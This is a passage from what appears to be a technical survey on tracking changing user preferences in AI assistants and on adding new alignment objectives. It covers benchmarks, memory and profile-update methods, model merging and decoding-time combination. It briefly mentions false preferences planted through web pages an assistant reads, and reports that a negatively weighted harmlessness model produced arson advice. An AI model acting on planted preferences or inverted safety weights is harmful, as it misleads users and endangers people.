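Search was less of an obstacle here than in *HorizonBench*. LightMem, a memory system tested with GPT-4o mini writing the answers, retrieved the new information for 67.8% of the requests that mentioned neither fact. Even when it retrieved that information, it answered 78.6% of the requests wrongly. When new information arrived, LightMem often found the conflicting old memory but marked it for revision only 3.3% of the time. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that checks old memories whenever new information arrives, which raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

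*PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences that emerge and become more detailed over many conversations instead of being replaced. It also adds vague requests and changes of subject, and rewrites some messages in the style of real users. In the version without these additions, the best models correctly answered 88.2% of multiple-choice questions about one area of life and 95.5% of those that combined several areas. Free conversation was harder, and in the same version, memory systems using GPT-4o mini satisfied a simulated user with their first reply at most 55% of the time in one area and 33% across several.

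*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these benchmarks built on real conversations. It uses 2,500 histories from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with language models. But GPT-5.2 wrote the new conversation that updates each user's information, and people checked it. The tested model receives the stored memories and the new conversation and has to produce the updated memories. The score, called F1, is high only if the model produces most of the correct memories and few wrong ones. GPT-5.2 scored highest at 0.779, not far below the 0.844 that two human annotators reached when compared with each other.

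| Benchmark | Kind of change | Conversations | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HorizonBench* | An event implies a new preference | Simulated | 52.8% on the full test; 63.5% on the 200-question subset |
| STALE | New information makes an old fact untrue | Simulated | 55.2%, or 68.0% with the prototype |
| PersonaMem | The user states the change | Simulated | About 52% |
| PersonaMem-v2 | Mostly preferences revealed in passing, some of which change | Simulated | 55% |
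| Memora | The user adds, revises and withdraws preferences | Simulated | 53.4 out of 100 for recommendations over three months |
| PERMA | Preferences become more detailed | Simulated, partly in the style of real users | 88.2% for one area, 95.5% for several |
| AlpsBench | New information adds to or modifies stored memories | Real histories, updates written by a model | F1 of 0.779 |

The scores can't be ranked against each other because the benchmarks differ in format, difficulty and the models they cover. Only *HorizonBench* has results for models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. The scores are similar, near 50%, partly because researchers tend to discard questions that are easy for current models. None of the benchmarks uses a preference change that a real person went through and later confirmed.

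### Whether to infer the change or ask

Every question in *HorizonBench* has one correct reply, so a model can't ask the user what they want now. In a real conversation it often should ask, because most life events don't change most preferences. In the 13-week survey, the events counted as changing preferences produced large changes in only about 8% of all the ratings tied to events, and some of those changes were probably noise.

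Suppose, then, that an event has an 8% chance of changing a related preference, and that when the preference does change, the assistant guesses the new one correctly 85% of the time, which is how often a single annotator was right. In 100 such cases, an assistant that keeps the old preference is wrong 8 times, while one that always switches to its guess is wrong about 93 times. If the chance of a change is 80%, keeping the old preference is wrong 80 times and switching is wrong 32 times.

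Asking the user would prevent most of these errors, but asking 100 questions to catch 8 changes would be tiresome. Asking makes more sense when an event bears directly on the preference and a wrong answer would matter. *HorizonBench* makes preference changes look more common than they are, because 59% of its questions concern changed preferences. A model trained to do well on such a mixture could infer too often that an event such as a promotion has changed the user's preferences.

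The assistant can also act on its guess and say so. If a user has mentioned a broken leg, it could leave cycling out of a commute plan and explain why, which barely inconveniences the user if the leg has healed. In Chen's case, it could give the three-step plan and offer a story as well. Telling the user is also more respectful after a diagnosis or a bereavement, since a user who mentions one may not want the assistant to quietly change how it treats them.

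Asking the user helps only if the assistant uses the answer. That answer would work much like the sentence added in the 200-question experiment, and even with that sentence, GPT-6 Astra picked the wrong reply about half the time.

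## Updating a user profile as preferences change

A system that updates a user's profile after every signal will change it in response to noise, while one that updates rarely will keep serving outdated preferences. Suppose a user prefers either short or long answers, and each choice has a 20% chance of going against that preference, roughly the error rate from the three-day repeat test. A profile that copies the latest choice is wrong 20% of the time, while one that follows the majority of the last five choices is wrong 6% of the time if the preference stays the same. But when the preference changes, the majority is wrong 85% of the time after the first new choice, 65% after the second and 35% after the third. The majority rule makes fewer errors overall only if the preference changes less often than about once every 12 choices.

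Both rules treat every contradiction the same way. A system can instead work out what kind of contradiction it is, as recommender systems did before language models existed.

### Lessons from film ratings

In 2009 Yehuda Koren published a model for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict customers' film ratings using a dataset of about 100 million ratings and their dates. Koren first tried giving older ratings less weight. Predictions improved as the weights fell more slowly with age and were best when all ratings had equal weight, even though customers' tastes did change. Old ratings still hold information about lasting tastes, and giving them less weight discounts that information along with whatever is out of date.

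Koren therefore built change into the model. For example, a user's general tendency to give high or low ratings at time t is

b_u(t) = b_u + α_u · dev_u(t) + b_u,t.

The first term is a fixed level. The second is a gradual trend, where dev_u(t) grows with the distance in time from the user's average rating date and α_u is that user's rate of change. The third is a separate adjustment for each day, which accounts for effects such as a bad mood or another family member using the account. The daily adjustments can't predict ratings on future days, but they keep one unusual day from distorting the long-term estimate. With similar terms for tastes in kinds of film, the typical error fell from about 0.891 to 0.880 stars.

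A language model's users supply far fewer ratings than this, and much of the evidence about them is free text.

### SPRInG: retraining an adapter selectively

When preferences are stored in an adapter, updating means more training. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, retrain each user's adapter at intervals, using only the 30% of new interactions with the highest "drift score". The score compares how probable the user's actual text is under the base model and under the same model with the adapter:

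drift score = (log p_base − log p_adapted) + α · log p_base.

Here log p is the average log probability per token, and α is 1. The part in brackets, called novelty, is high when the adapter predicts the text worse than the base model does, which suggests that the user is no longer following the habits the adapter learned. The last term lowers the score of text that is also improbable under the base model, such as gibberish.

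Suppose an adapter has learned from a user's long, formal product reviews, and two new reviews arrive:

| Invented interaction | log p_base | log p_adapted | Novelty | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another long, formal review | −2.4 | −1.9 | −0.5 | −2.9 |
| A short, chatty review | −2.0 | −2.6 | 0.6 | −1.4 |

The chatty review scores higher, so SPRInG is more likely to train on it. A garbled message with log probabilities of −5.0 and −5.8 would have even higher novelty (0.8), but SPRInG would probably exclude it because of its low score (−4.2).

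The chatty review would get the same score whether the user wrote it in a hurry or had started writing in a new style. SPRInG also trains on the top-scoring 30% of examples in every period, even when nothing about the user has changed, so it ranks examples but doesn't detect change.

After training, SPRInG scores the selected examples again with the updated adapter, together with those it had stored before. It keeps the 50 with the highest scores in a buffer, because these are the ones the adapter still predicts badly. When the user makes a request, a keyword search looks for up to two similar examples in the buffer. The adapted model then calculates the probabilities of the next token twice, with and without those examples in the prompt, and SPRInG averages the two:

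p_final = 0.5 · p_with examples + 0.5 · p_without.

Suppose an abstract so far reads "We propose a". Without examples, the model gives "new" a probability of 0.5 and "novel" 0.3. With two of the researcher's old abstracts in the prompt, it gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The averages are 0.30 and 0.55, so the model writes "novel". If nothing in the buffer is similar enough, SPRInG skips the calculation with examples, as it did for 8% of abstracts and 59% of reviews.

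### How much the writing drifted

Kim and Kim tested SPRInG on LongLaMP, using 100 researchers' abstracts and 100 Amazon customers' reviews. They put each person's writing in date order and divided it into five periods. To check that it had changed, they measured the difference between the first and last periods and divided it by the difference between random samples of the same person's writing:

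| Aspect of the writing | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning | 7.1 times | 4.1 times |
| Topic keywords | 1.9 times | not measured |
| Wording | 2.0 times | 2.4 times |
| Style, from words like "the" and "of" | 2.8 times | 4.3 times |
| Positive or negative tone | not measured | 2.2 times |
| Star ratings given | not measured | 2.7 times |

Every difference was larger between the first and last periods than between the first and second, as one would expect from gradual drift. But Kim and Kim do not claim that every difference came from a change in preferences. Researchers move to new subjects, and customers buy different products. Each researcher also had more than 500 publications, so co-authors probably wrote many of the abstracts.

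### What the gains show

The main results use ROUGE, which measures the overlap between the model's text and what the person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

| Method | Abstracts, ROUGE-1 | Abstracts, ROUGE-L | Reviews, ROUGE-1 | Reviews, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.301 | 0.147 | 0.302 | 0.125 |
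| Adapter trained on the latest period only | 0.319 | 0.153 | 0.307 | 0.125 |
| CAMA, the strongest earlier method for repeated updates | 0.337 | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.125 |
| SPRInG's adapter without the buffer | 0.324 | 0.155 | 0.313 | 0.125 |
| SPRInG | 0.350 | 0.190 | 0.326 | 0.142 |

SPRInG did best in every period, but its adapter alone did worse than CAMA on abstracts. Most of SPRInG's advantage comes from showing the model examples of the person's past writing.

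The evidence that the drift score detects drift is weak. With α set to infinity, the score doesn't depend on the adapter at all, and it selects the texts to which the base model assigns the highest probability. The adapter then scored 0.323 on abstracts, compared with 0.324 for the normal setting, and there was no difference on reviews. Selecting 30% of the interactions at random gave 0.312 on both tasks, which is better than training on everything (0.300 and 0.309). Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on less data.

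Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether a system keeps up with a person. Kim and Kim tested 20 researchers by replacing each one's work in the third and fourth periods with another researcher's, then switching back. ROUGE-1 changed by at most 0.007 and ROUGE-L by at most 0.001. They interpret this as robustness to sudden shifts, but it could equally mean that ROUGE mostly reflects what all abstracts have in common. A score that hardly changes when the person is replaced is of little use for detecting subtler changes within one person. No users judged the results, but GPT-4o mini judged SPRInG better than CAMA 56% of the time on abstracts and 68% on reviews, counting ties as half.

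### CAPTURE: different rates of fading

Koren's result is a warning against fading everything at one rate. CAPTURE, which Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, describe, sorts preferences into three layers that fade at different rates. Confidence in a preference falls in proportion to e^(−γt), where t is the number of days since any evidence last supported it:

| Layer | Rate γ per day | Time to fall by half | Left after 14 days | Left after 90 days |
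|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, such as a profession's needs | 0.01 | 69 days | 87% | 41% |
| Contextual, such as preferences for one project | 0.1 | 7 days | 25% | 0.01% |
| Passing, such as a goal for one session | 0.5 | 1.4 days | 0.1% | practically nothing |

A learned factor adjusts these values, and new supporting evidence resets the elapsed time to zero. When Hossain and colleagues had the system learn the three rates as well, all three moved towards 0.08, and the system tracked 3.1 percentage points fewer of the users' real preference changes.

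Hossain and colleagues chose the rates by trying several values on simulated histories of only 12 to 20 events, usually hours apart and never more than 14 days apart, so the rates are not estimates of how long human preferences last. Counting days also works badly for some contextual preferences. A user who wants step-by-step help with a yearly tax return would have to explain this again every year. A developer could instead count the times the preference could have appeared but didn't.

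### Six responses to a contradiction

When a new signal contradicts the profile, CAPTURE chooses among six actions. Suppose the profile records a preference for detailed technical explanations, and the user now asks for short summaries with no code:

| Action | When it is right |
|---|---|
| Keep the old preference | The user was being sarcastic after a long answer |
| Add a new preference | The request concerns something the profile doesn't cover |
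| Narrow the old preference | The user wants short summaries only for team meetings |
| Revise the old preference | The user has become a manager and no longer works with code |
| Hold the new claim | The evidence is too weak to act on yet |
| Ask the user | Several of the other actions are about equally likely to be right |

A claim on hold can't affect any answer. CAPTURE drops it after 14 days unless further evidence supports it. Overwriting a stable preference takes two confident statements by the user in separate sessions, or three in the same session.

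Hossain and colleagues tested this on 480 simulated histories. "Real changes followed" is the share of genuine changes that the assistant's answers reflected, and "false updates" is the share of jokes, typos and weak hints that changed the active profile.

| Method | Real changes followed | False updates |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the most recent statements | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Replace the old preference whenever a new one contradicts it | 81.5% | 24.1% |
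| Accept only what the user says directly | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Ordinary neural network trained on the same labels, without layers | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% |

The ordinary network performs almost as well as CAPTURE, so most of the improvement seems to come from training on labelled examples of real and apparent change. CAPTURE's layers and fading rates add less. CAPTURE recognized context switches much better than the method that always replaces the old preference, narrowing that preference 71% of the time compared with 4%.

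The advantage was smaller on real conversations. Forty people used a plain assistant for two to three weeks, and the researchers then replayed their histories to each system. CAPTURE's answers beat unpersonalized ones 67.5% of the time, compared with 63.0% for the method that always replaces the old preference. The 95% intervals overlap considerably.

### Why recency and source are not enough

The simpler rules in the table look only at how recent a signal is or where it came from. Outsiders can also plant false preferences, for example on a web page that the assistant reads, and for this case Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that uses only the signal's source and the time since anything last supported the old preference:

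false update rate + missed update rate ≥ 1 − D.

D measures how differently real and false signals are distributed on those two features, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate). In a matched set of cases, D was about 0.34, so the rates of false and missed updates had to add up to at least 66%. Accepting only what the user said directly gave 21% false updates and 46% missed ones, a total of 67%. Making the rule stricter or looser can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

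The same mathematics applies to any two kinds of signal. A joke and a change of mind both come from the user, so a system can't tell them apart by their source. It needs other evidence, such as whether the user has gone back and forth before or has since acted on the new preference.

### Reweighting competing explanations

CAPTURE picks one action for each signal. HyperTrace keeps five written hypotheses about a user and reweights them after each choice, so it doesn't have to settle on one while evidence builds up.

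The following invented example has three hypotheses. Under each one, the user makes the predicted choice 80% of the time. After every choice, the system multiplies each hypothesis's weight by 0.8 if the hypothesis predicted that choice or by 0.2 if it didn't, then rescales the weights to sum to 100%.

| | Always wants short answers | Short at work, long at home | Now wants long answers everywhere |
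|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| User picks a long answer at home | 27% | 55% | 18% |
| User picks a long answer at work | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| User picks another long answer at work | 7% | 15% | 78% |

The first long answer makes a context switch the best explanation, and the next two make a replacement more likely.

Multiplication alone would make a long history hard to overcome. After 20 consistent choices at these probabilities, the system would need 20 opposite ones to get back to where it started. HyperTrace avoids this by rewriting or replacing weak hypotheses during a session and merging the result into long-term memory at the end:

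new long-term weight = (1 − a) · old long-term weight + a · session weight,

a = (1 − e^(−n)) · √(1 − H).

Here n is the number of informative turns, and H measures how evenly the weights are spread, from 0 when one hypothesis has all the weight to 1 when they are equal. In the example, n is 3 and H is 0.61, so a is about 0.6. A long-term weight of 10% on "now wants long answers everywhere" would rise to about 51% after this one session, which is a fast update for three choices. The formula accounts for how decisive the session was, but not for whether other sessions agree with it.

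Shen and colleagues report that HyperTrace skipped 49% of the turns in PRISM as uninformative. When it had to learn from all of them, its accuracy in predicting choices after the twentieth turn fell from 61.4% to 50.5%. Accuracy fell to 54.6% without gradual merging and to 55.7% without topic labels on the stored hypotheses. These are large effects for a test with only 50 users. In a separate test, HyperTrace received only a fifth of the users' choices and still scored 55.7%, compared with 45.8% for a running summary.

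PRISM's participants typically spent about 70 minutes on the whole study, so their sessions differ mainly in subject. The results therefore show that HyperTrace handles context switches, but they don't show whether it tracks preferences that change over months. Tracing cost 2.8 cents per turn with GPT-5 and 1.3 cents with a mixture of cheaper models.

### Beliefs with evidence, scope and status

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also treats memory as a set of beliefs about the user, but without numerical weights. A 9-billion-parameter model reads the history and the current request, then writes a short list of records for the model that will answer. Each record contains a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. The status marks the preference as active, superseded by a later one, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it. If a user wanted oat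 milk for only one delivery, for example, the preference would stay on record with that scope, so it shouldn't affect later orders.

HabitusMem writes these records from scratch for each request, so an early mistake doesn't persist in a stored profile. This takes about 17 seconds of computation per request on one graphics card.

On PersonaMem-v2, which includes changed preferences and requests to forget, a large Qwen model answered 53.7% of questions correctly with HabitusMem's records. It scored 48.9% with the best competing memory system, 56.9% with the full history and 44.6% with no memory. Little of HabitusMem's gain comes from tracking change. Removing the evidence, scope and status fields throughout training lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. Leaving out the training examples that taught the writer to revise old beliefs raised accuracy by 0.7 points with Qwen and lowered it by 1.1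 with a DeepSeek model. Without the request, accuracy fell much further, to 40.0%.

PersonaMem-v2 may not be a demanding test of keeping up with recent preference changes. In these experiments, HabitusMem read only about the first quarter of each history. Replacing most of that text with the latest messages lowered accuracy by 3 points with Qwen, which suggests that few questions depended on late changes.

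Lu and colleagues therefore also wrote small tests in which only one detail of the history varied, with ten cases of each kind:

| What the history contained | Correct answers, Qwen | Correct answers, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| An active preference | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| A superseded preference | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| A retracted preference | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| A preference that applies only with a partner, when the user is alone | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

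The records marked every retracted preference correctly, but both answering models usually used those preferences anyway. Superseded preferences are easier to handle, perhaps because the record contains a replacement. A developer might do better to remove retracted preferences before the answering model sees them, but the model would then have no warning about what to avoid and could suggest it by chance.

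### When a question is worth asking

Asking the user takes time, and the answer may be wrong. Hossain and colleagues prove that, if both kinds of wrong decision cost the same and the system simply follows the user's answer, it should ask when

cost of asking + error rate of the answer < error rate of deciding silently,

with the cost measured on a scale where a wrong decision costs 1. If the system thinks there is a 70% chance that a preference has changed, its best silent decision is to update, and it will be wrong 30% of the time.

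In their simulations, the penalty for delaying an answer by one turn was 0.094, and 8% of users' answers were wrong, which gives a threshold of about 17%. They present this threshold only as an illustration, because they measured the penalty on a different scale from the proof's. Real people may also answer less reliably than the simulated users, and with a 20% error rate, the threshold would be 29%.

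The table applies both thresholds to a user who picked long answers in March and short ones in June, assuming as before that one preference in ten really changes in that time and that 20% of choices are errors:

| Choices in March and June | Chance of a real change | Error if the system decides silently | Ask at 17%? | Ask at 29%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long, then one short | 19% | 19% | Yes, narrowly | No, keep the old preference |
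| Two long, then two short | 47% | 47% | Yes | Yes |
| Three long, then three short | 78% | 22% | Yes | No, update |
| Four long, then four short | 93% | 7% | No, update | No, update |

Questions are most useful when the evidence has cast doubt on the old preference but has not yet established a new one. The threshold for asking also depends on the stakes. If a wrong decision would do ten times as much harm, the burden of asking, relative to that harm, falls to about 0.009, and if 8% of answers are wrong, the threshold drops to 9%. An assistant should therefore ask about a possible allergy on much weaker evidence than about tone.

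CAPTURE uses a simpler rule. It asks a question when it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three or four equally likely actions. This threshold was set to allow at most one question in 12 turns. About 79% of its questions came at points labeled in the simulation as needing one, and it asked at 70% of such points.

### Choosing the update

Nguyen and colleagues warn against applying a single newest-wins rule to every conflict. They distinguish a newer preference that replaces an old one from two preferences that are valid in different contexts, and both from a correction, where the stored information was wrong from the start. After a correction, the system should remove the mistaken entry and anything it inferred from it. For the other cases, a developer could begin with these rules:

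| Likely cause | Evidence for it | Change to the profile | What happens to the old preference | When to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | One contradictory choice, especially between similar answers | None, or hold the new claim until more evidence arrives | It stays active | Only if a mistake could do harm |
| Context switch | Contradictions occur in one kind of situation, and the old preference still holds elsewhere | Add the new preference with its own scope | It stays active with a narrower scope | When the request doesn't reveal the situation |
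| Preference drift | Many small moves in one direction over weeks or months | Shift the estimate gradually, or retrain the adapter on a mixture of old and recent examples | It loses weight gradually | Occasionally, by showing the user the profile |
| Replacement | A clear statement from the user, or a relevant event followed by several consistent choices | Make the new preference active and record the date | Mark it superseded and keep it out of ordinary prompts | When the event is the only evidence |

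## Adding an objective the system was not built for

Updating a user's profile works only if the system can already represent the new preference. If a user comes to prefer short answers, the system can give more weight to brevity. But if a user starts wanting a source for every factual claim, the system may have no reward model for sourcing and no comparisons that show who wants it. Guan and colleagues describe systems that infer preferences by placing each of a user's examples on a fixed list of dimensions, and they consider choosing those dimensions an open problem.

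Who adds the objective also affects how much data is available and whose answers change. A user can usually supply only a sentence and perhaps a few corrections, and changes only the answers they receive themselves. A developer who adds an objective for everybody can pay for thousands of comparisons, but also changes the answers given to people who never asked for it.

### Weighted sums

The usual way to combine objectives is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results, as the factorized personal rewards do with their features. Suppose a system can choose among three answers, and at first scores them only on helpfulness and brevity, with equal weights. The developer then adds sourcing with a weight of 0.3 and reduces the other two weights from 0.5 to 0.35, so that they still add up to 1:

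| Answer | Helpfulness | Brevity | Sourcing | Total with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Total with weights (0.35, 0.35, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.415 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.70** | 0.55 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 | **0.69** |

The choice moves from B to C, and would do so at any sourcing weight above 0.125.

If the developer does this for everyone, the new objective can cancel out personalization. Before the change, users who cared mostly about helpfulness got A and the rest got B. With a weight of 0.3 on sourcing, C wins for every user who gives helpfulness any weight and ties with B for users who care only about brevity. With a weight of 0.1, C wins only for users who put between 56% and 78% of their remaining weight on helpfulness, and the others keep the answer they had.

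The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If sourcing ran from 0 to 100 while the others ran from 0 to 1, it could dominate the combined score even with a small weight. A developer should therefore put all scores on a common scale, for example by subtracting each objective's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

### Compromises that weighted sums miss

An answer is Pareto-optimal if no other available answer is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. These answers form the Pareto front. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) gives informativeness and conciseness as an example of objectives that often conflict, so beyond some point a model can improve on one only by getting worse on the other.

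All three answers in the example are on the Pareto front even when sourcing is left out, because C is less helpful than A but shorter, and more helpful than B but longer. Yet no weighting of helpfulness and brevity alone ranks C first. C beats B only if the weight on helpfulness is above 0.75, and beats A only if that weight is below 0.6. On a graph of helpfulness against brevity, C lies below the straight line from A to B, and a weighted sum never ranks a point there first.

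A system that gave A a third of the time and B two-thirds of the time would average 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.6 for brevity, slightly better than C. But a user who asks one question would still get one of the two extremes.

Setting minimum scores avoids this problem. For example, choosing the most helpful answer with a brevity score of at least 0.4 gives C. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) trains models this way, maximizing one objective while keeping the others above set limits. A minimum also suits an objective that a developer requires, because a user's strong preference for brevity can't outweigh it.

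### What each method needs

These calculations assume that the system already has finished answers to choose from. Getting a model to write good answers for a new combination of objectives takes different amounts of work depending on the method:

| Method | What a new objective requires | Cost when answering |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model on the weighted reward | A way to score the objective, and a training run for every set of weights | One model |
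| Train one model that takes the weights as input | A way to score the objective, and retraining with a longer list of weights | One model |
| Merge separately trained models | One new model with the same architecture and starting point | One merged model |
| Combine models during decoding | One new model that divides text into the same tokens | Every model runs for every token |
| Rewrite finished answers | A description in words | A second model rewrites each answer |

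*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes the version in which one model takes the objectives' weights as input. The model can serve any mixture of the objectives it has learned, so changing the weights requires no retraining, but it has no input for the weight of a new objective.

### Merging models

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model for each preference, all from the same 7-billion-parameter starting point, and then averaged their weights:

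merged model = w₁ · model₁ + … + w_n · model_n.

The experiments used six preferences in three opposing pairs, such as concise versus very informative. A user has one preference from each pair, which gives eight combinations. Ten pairs would give 1,024 combinations but require training only 20 models, one for each preference.

A test of new preferences added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations from eight to 16. Merging required only two new models, while the main alternative, a single model trained on all the combinations, had to be retrained. GPT-4 preferred the merged models in 59% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Only GPT-4 judged the new styles, and it had disagreed with human judges in the original test, where it preferred the merged models 53% of the time and they preferred the jointly trained model 56% of the time. The new styles were also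 alternatives to existing ones, so each user still had three preferences, and the test doesn't show what happens when a fourth model is merged with the other three.

Merging still requires someone to choose the weights. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen and colleagues estimate them from a user's comparisons. They trained 16 to 29 models per task, each specializing in one measure of quality. Their method starts with equal weights, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to find other weights that are plausible given the user's choices, and merges the models using the average of those weights. With 100 comparisons per simulated user, the merged model beat an equal mixture 92% of the time for summaries of radiology reports, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories.

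A separate model trained on each user's 100 comparisons beat the merged one 62% to 92% of the time. A simpler estimate of the weights that didn't start from equal values also won on all three tasks. Merging is therefore mainly a way to avoid training a model for each user.

The method learns from differences in the scores of the answers a user compared, so a developer who has kept those answers can score them on a new objective, such as sourcing, and re-estimate the user's weights without asking the user anything. This works only if enough of the old pairs differed on that objective.

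### Combining models during decoding

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove that averaging parameters has no general guarantee. Even if each model is the best possible for its own objective, the best model for a weighted reward may not be any average of them. They instead combine the models' predictions, choosing the token a with the highest value of

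π₁(a)^w₁ × … × π_M(a)^w_M,

where π_i(a) is the probability that model i gives the token. Steering with a single personal reward also adjusts token probabilities, but here each objective has its own model.

Suppose an answer has made its point, and the next token will either end it or begin a sentence with "According":

| | Helpfulness model | Brevity model | Sourcing model | Combined, weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Combined, weights (0.35, 0.35, 0.3) |
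|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the answer | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.02 | **0.57** | 0.21 |
| "According" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.17 | **0.28** |

With the sourcing model included, the answer goes on to cite a source.

Shi and colleagues tested this with models trained to be helpful, harmless and humorous. When the three objectives were weighted equally, the combined reward was 12.8% higher than when the models' parameters were merged. Retraining on the weighted reward still gave a better balance between harmlessness and humour, but it took much more compute.

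The models can differ in size, so a developer may be able to add one that someone else trained. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models for safety and general quality. With most of the weight on the coding model, the mixture solved 45.1% of coding problems on the first attempt, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone, and it also did better in reasoning and safety. With equal weights, the coding score fell to 22.0%, lower than any of the three models scored alone, so a mixture can do worse than its weakest member.

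Weights can also be negative, which turns an objective into its opposite. When Shi and colleagues gave the harmlessness model a negative weight, the mixture produced enthusiastic advice about setting fire to a house. If users can set their own weights, the developer should set a minimum for the weights on safety objectives.

### MetaAligner and objectives described in words

Users who add an objective rarely have a model trained for it, so *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets them describe the objective in a sentence. A second model receives the request, the assistant's answer and a list of objectives, and rewrites the answer to improve it on those objectives. This model doesn't need access to the assistant's weights, so it also works with commercial models.

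The model was trained on pairs of answers, labeled with the objectives on which one answer was better than the other. In each training example, the model had to turn the answer that was worse on those objectives into the better one. If one answer was funnier and the other more helpful, the pair produced two examples, one in each direction. Because the set of objectives changed from example to example, the model had to use their descriptions to determine what to improve.

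In an early test of objectives a system had never been trained on, Yang and colleagues used versions of MetaAligner trained on four objectives (following instructions, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness). They then added six more, one at a time, to the list in the prompt. One was specificity, described as "The response should refer to facts and details and avoid vague arguments." MetaAligner rewrote Llama 2 70B's answers to 2,700 requests, and GPT-4 compared each rewritten answer with a reference answer.

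The 7-billion-parameter MetaAligner raised the win rate against the reference answers by 25.2 points for specificity, 17.5 for readability and 14.5 for factuality. When the prompt included all ten objectives, the average gain over the original answers on the six new objectives was 14.3 points.

Win rates on the four trained objectives stayed broadly stable as the list of objectives grew, and each new objective generally kept its gain while it remained on the list. The trained objectives had higher win rates than most of the new ones.

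Adding a fairness objective, described as avoiding one-sided arguments and considering different points of view, improved fairness but lowered readability and factuality. This may be a real trade-off, since answers that cover more viewpoints are often longer and harder to follow.

Results depended heavily on the size of the rewriting model. The 1.1-billion-parameter version barely improved most of the new objectives. The average win rate across all six objectives was 48.5% for the 7-billion version and 61.3% for the 13-billion version. Only the 13-billion version handled conciseness well.

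One of the new objectives, factuality, is close to truthfulness, which MetaAligner had been trained on. Rewriting answers for one objective also tended to raise their scores on others, so part of each gain may come from better answers overall. A harder test would use an objective that better answers don't automatically meet, such as avoiding metaphors.

A weak rewriter can also make a strong model's answers worse. In a separate test on objectives it was trained on, the smallest MetaAligner lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's harmlessness win rate by 3.8 points. Yang and colleagues found that MetaAligner beat asking Llama 2 70B to revise its own answers on six of seven objectives, but assistants have become much stronger since 2024 and may revise much better. A developer should therefore first try putting the objective's description in the assistant's own prompt. Yang and colleagues also warn that anyone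 who can write objectives can write malicious ones.

### Later work on new preferences

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly still described preferences in words, but for individual users. In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2025) built AlignX, a dataset of more than 1.3 million examples organized by psychological and behavioural dimensions. They trained some models to use information about the user directly, and others to first infer the user's preferences from that information and then write an answer that suits those preferences.

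*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* reports that its models adapt well to preferences absent from training. The 17.06% gain in accuracy it reports is an average across four benchmarks and does not measure how well the models handle new preferences.

The same group then trained a model, AlignXplore, to write the descriptions automatically (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *Extended Inductive Reasoning for Personalized Preference Inference from Behavioral Signals*). It reasons about a user's behaviour and writes down the preferences that behaviour implies. It can revise the description as new evidence arrives without rereading the whole history. Accuracy was 15.49% higher on average than with the base model. A successor, AlignXplore+, writes descriptions meant to work with many models and tasks. This approach could record a preference no developer anticipated, because a text description has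 no fixed list of dimensions.

The best wording still depends on the model that receives it. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a system that rewrites a user's profile for each task and each answering model. The system improved results in 33 of 39 combinations of task and model while keeping only 23% of the profile's text. The gain averaged 3.8 points across all 39 combinations, with 7.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but only about 2 for GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B. A developer should therefore retest an objective's wording whenever the answering model changes.

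### What continued training does to earlier objectives

To add an objective for all users, developers often train the existing model further on it. This can cause the same forgetting as retraining one user's adapter, but for all users at once. *Sequential Preference Optimization* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes training on one objective after another with a method designed to preserve the earlier ones, and reports better results than competing methods.

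Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, measured how much a model loses under ordinary DPO without such protection. They trained adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model on one objective and then another, using four pairs of objectives in both orders. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs on which training moved the model towards the preferred answer, compared with the original model; an unchanged model would score 50%.

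| First objective | Second objective | Accuracy on the first before the second stage | Accuracy on the first afterwards | Share of the original gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 66% |
| Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 33% |
| Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 56% |
| Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 17% |
| Helpfulness (second dataset) | Harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 57% |
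| Harmlessness (second dataset) | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% | None |
| Following instructions | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | None |
| Honesty | Following instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | None |

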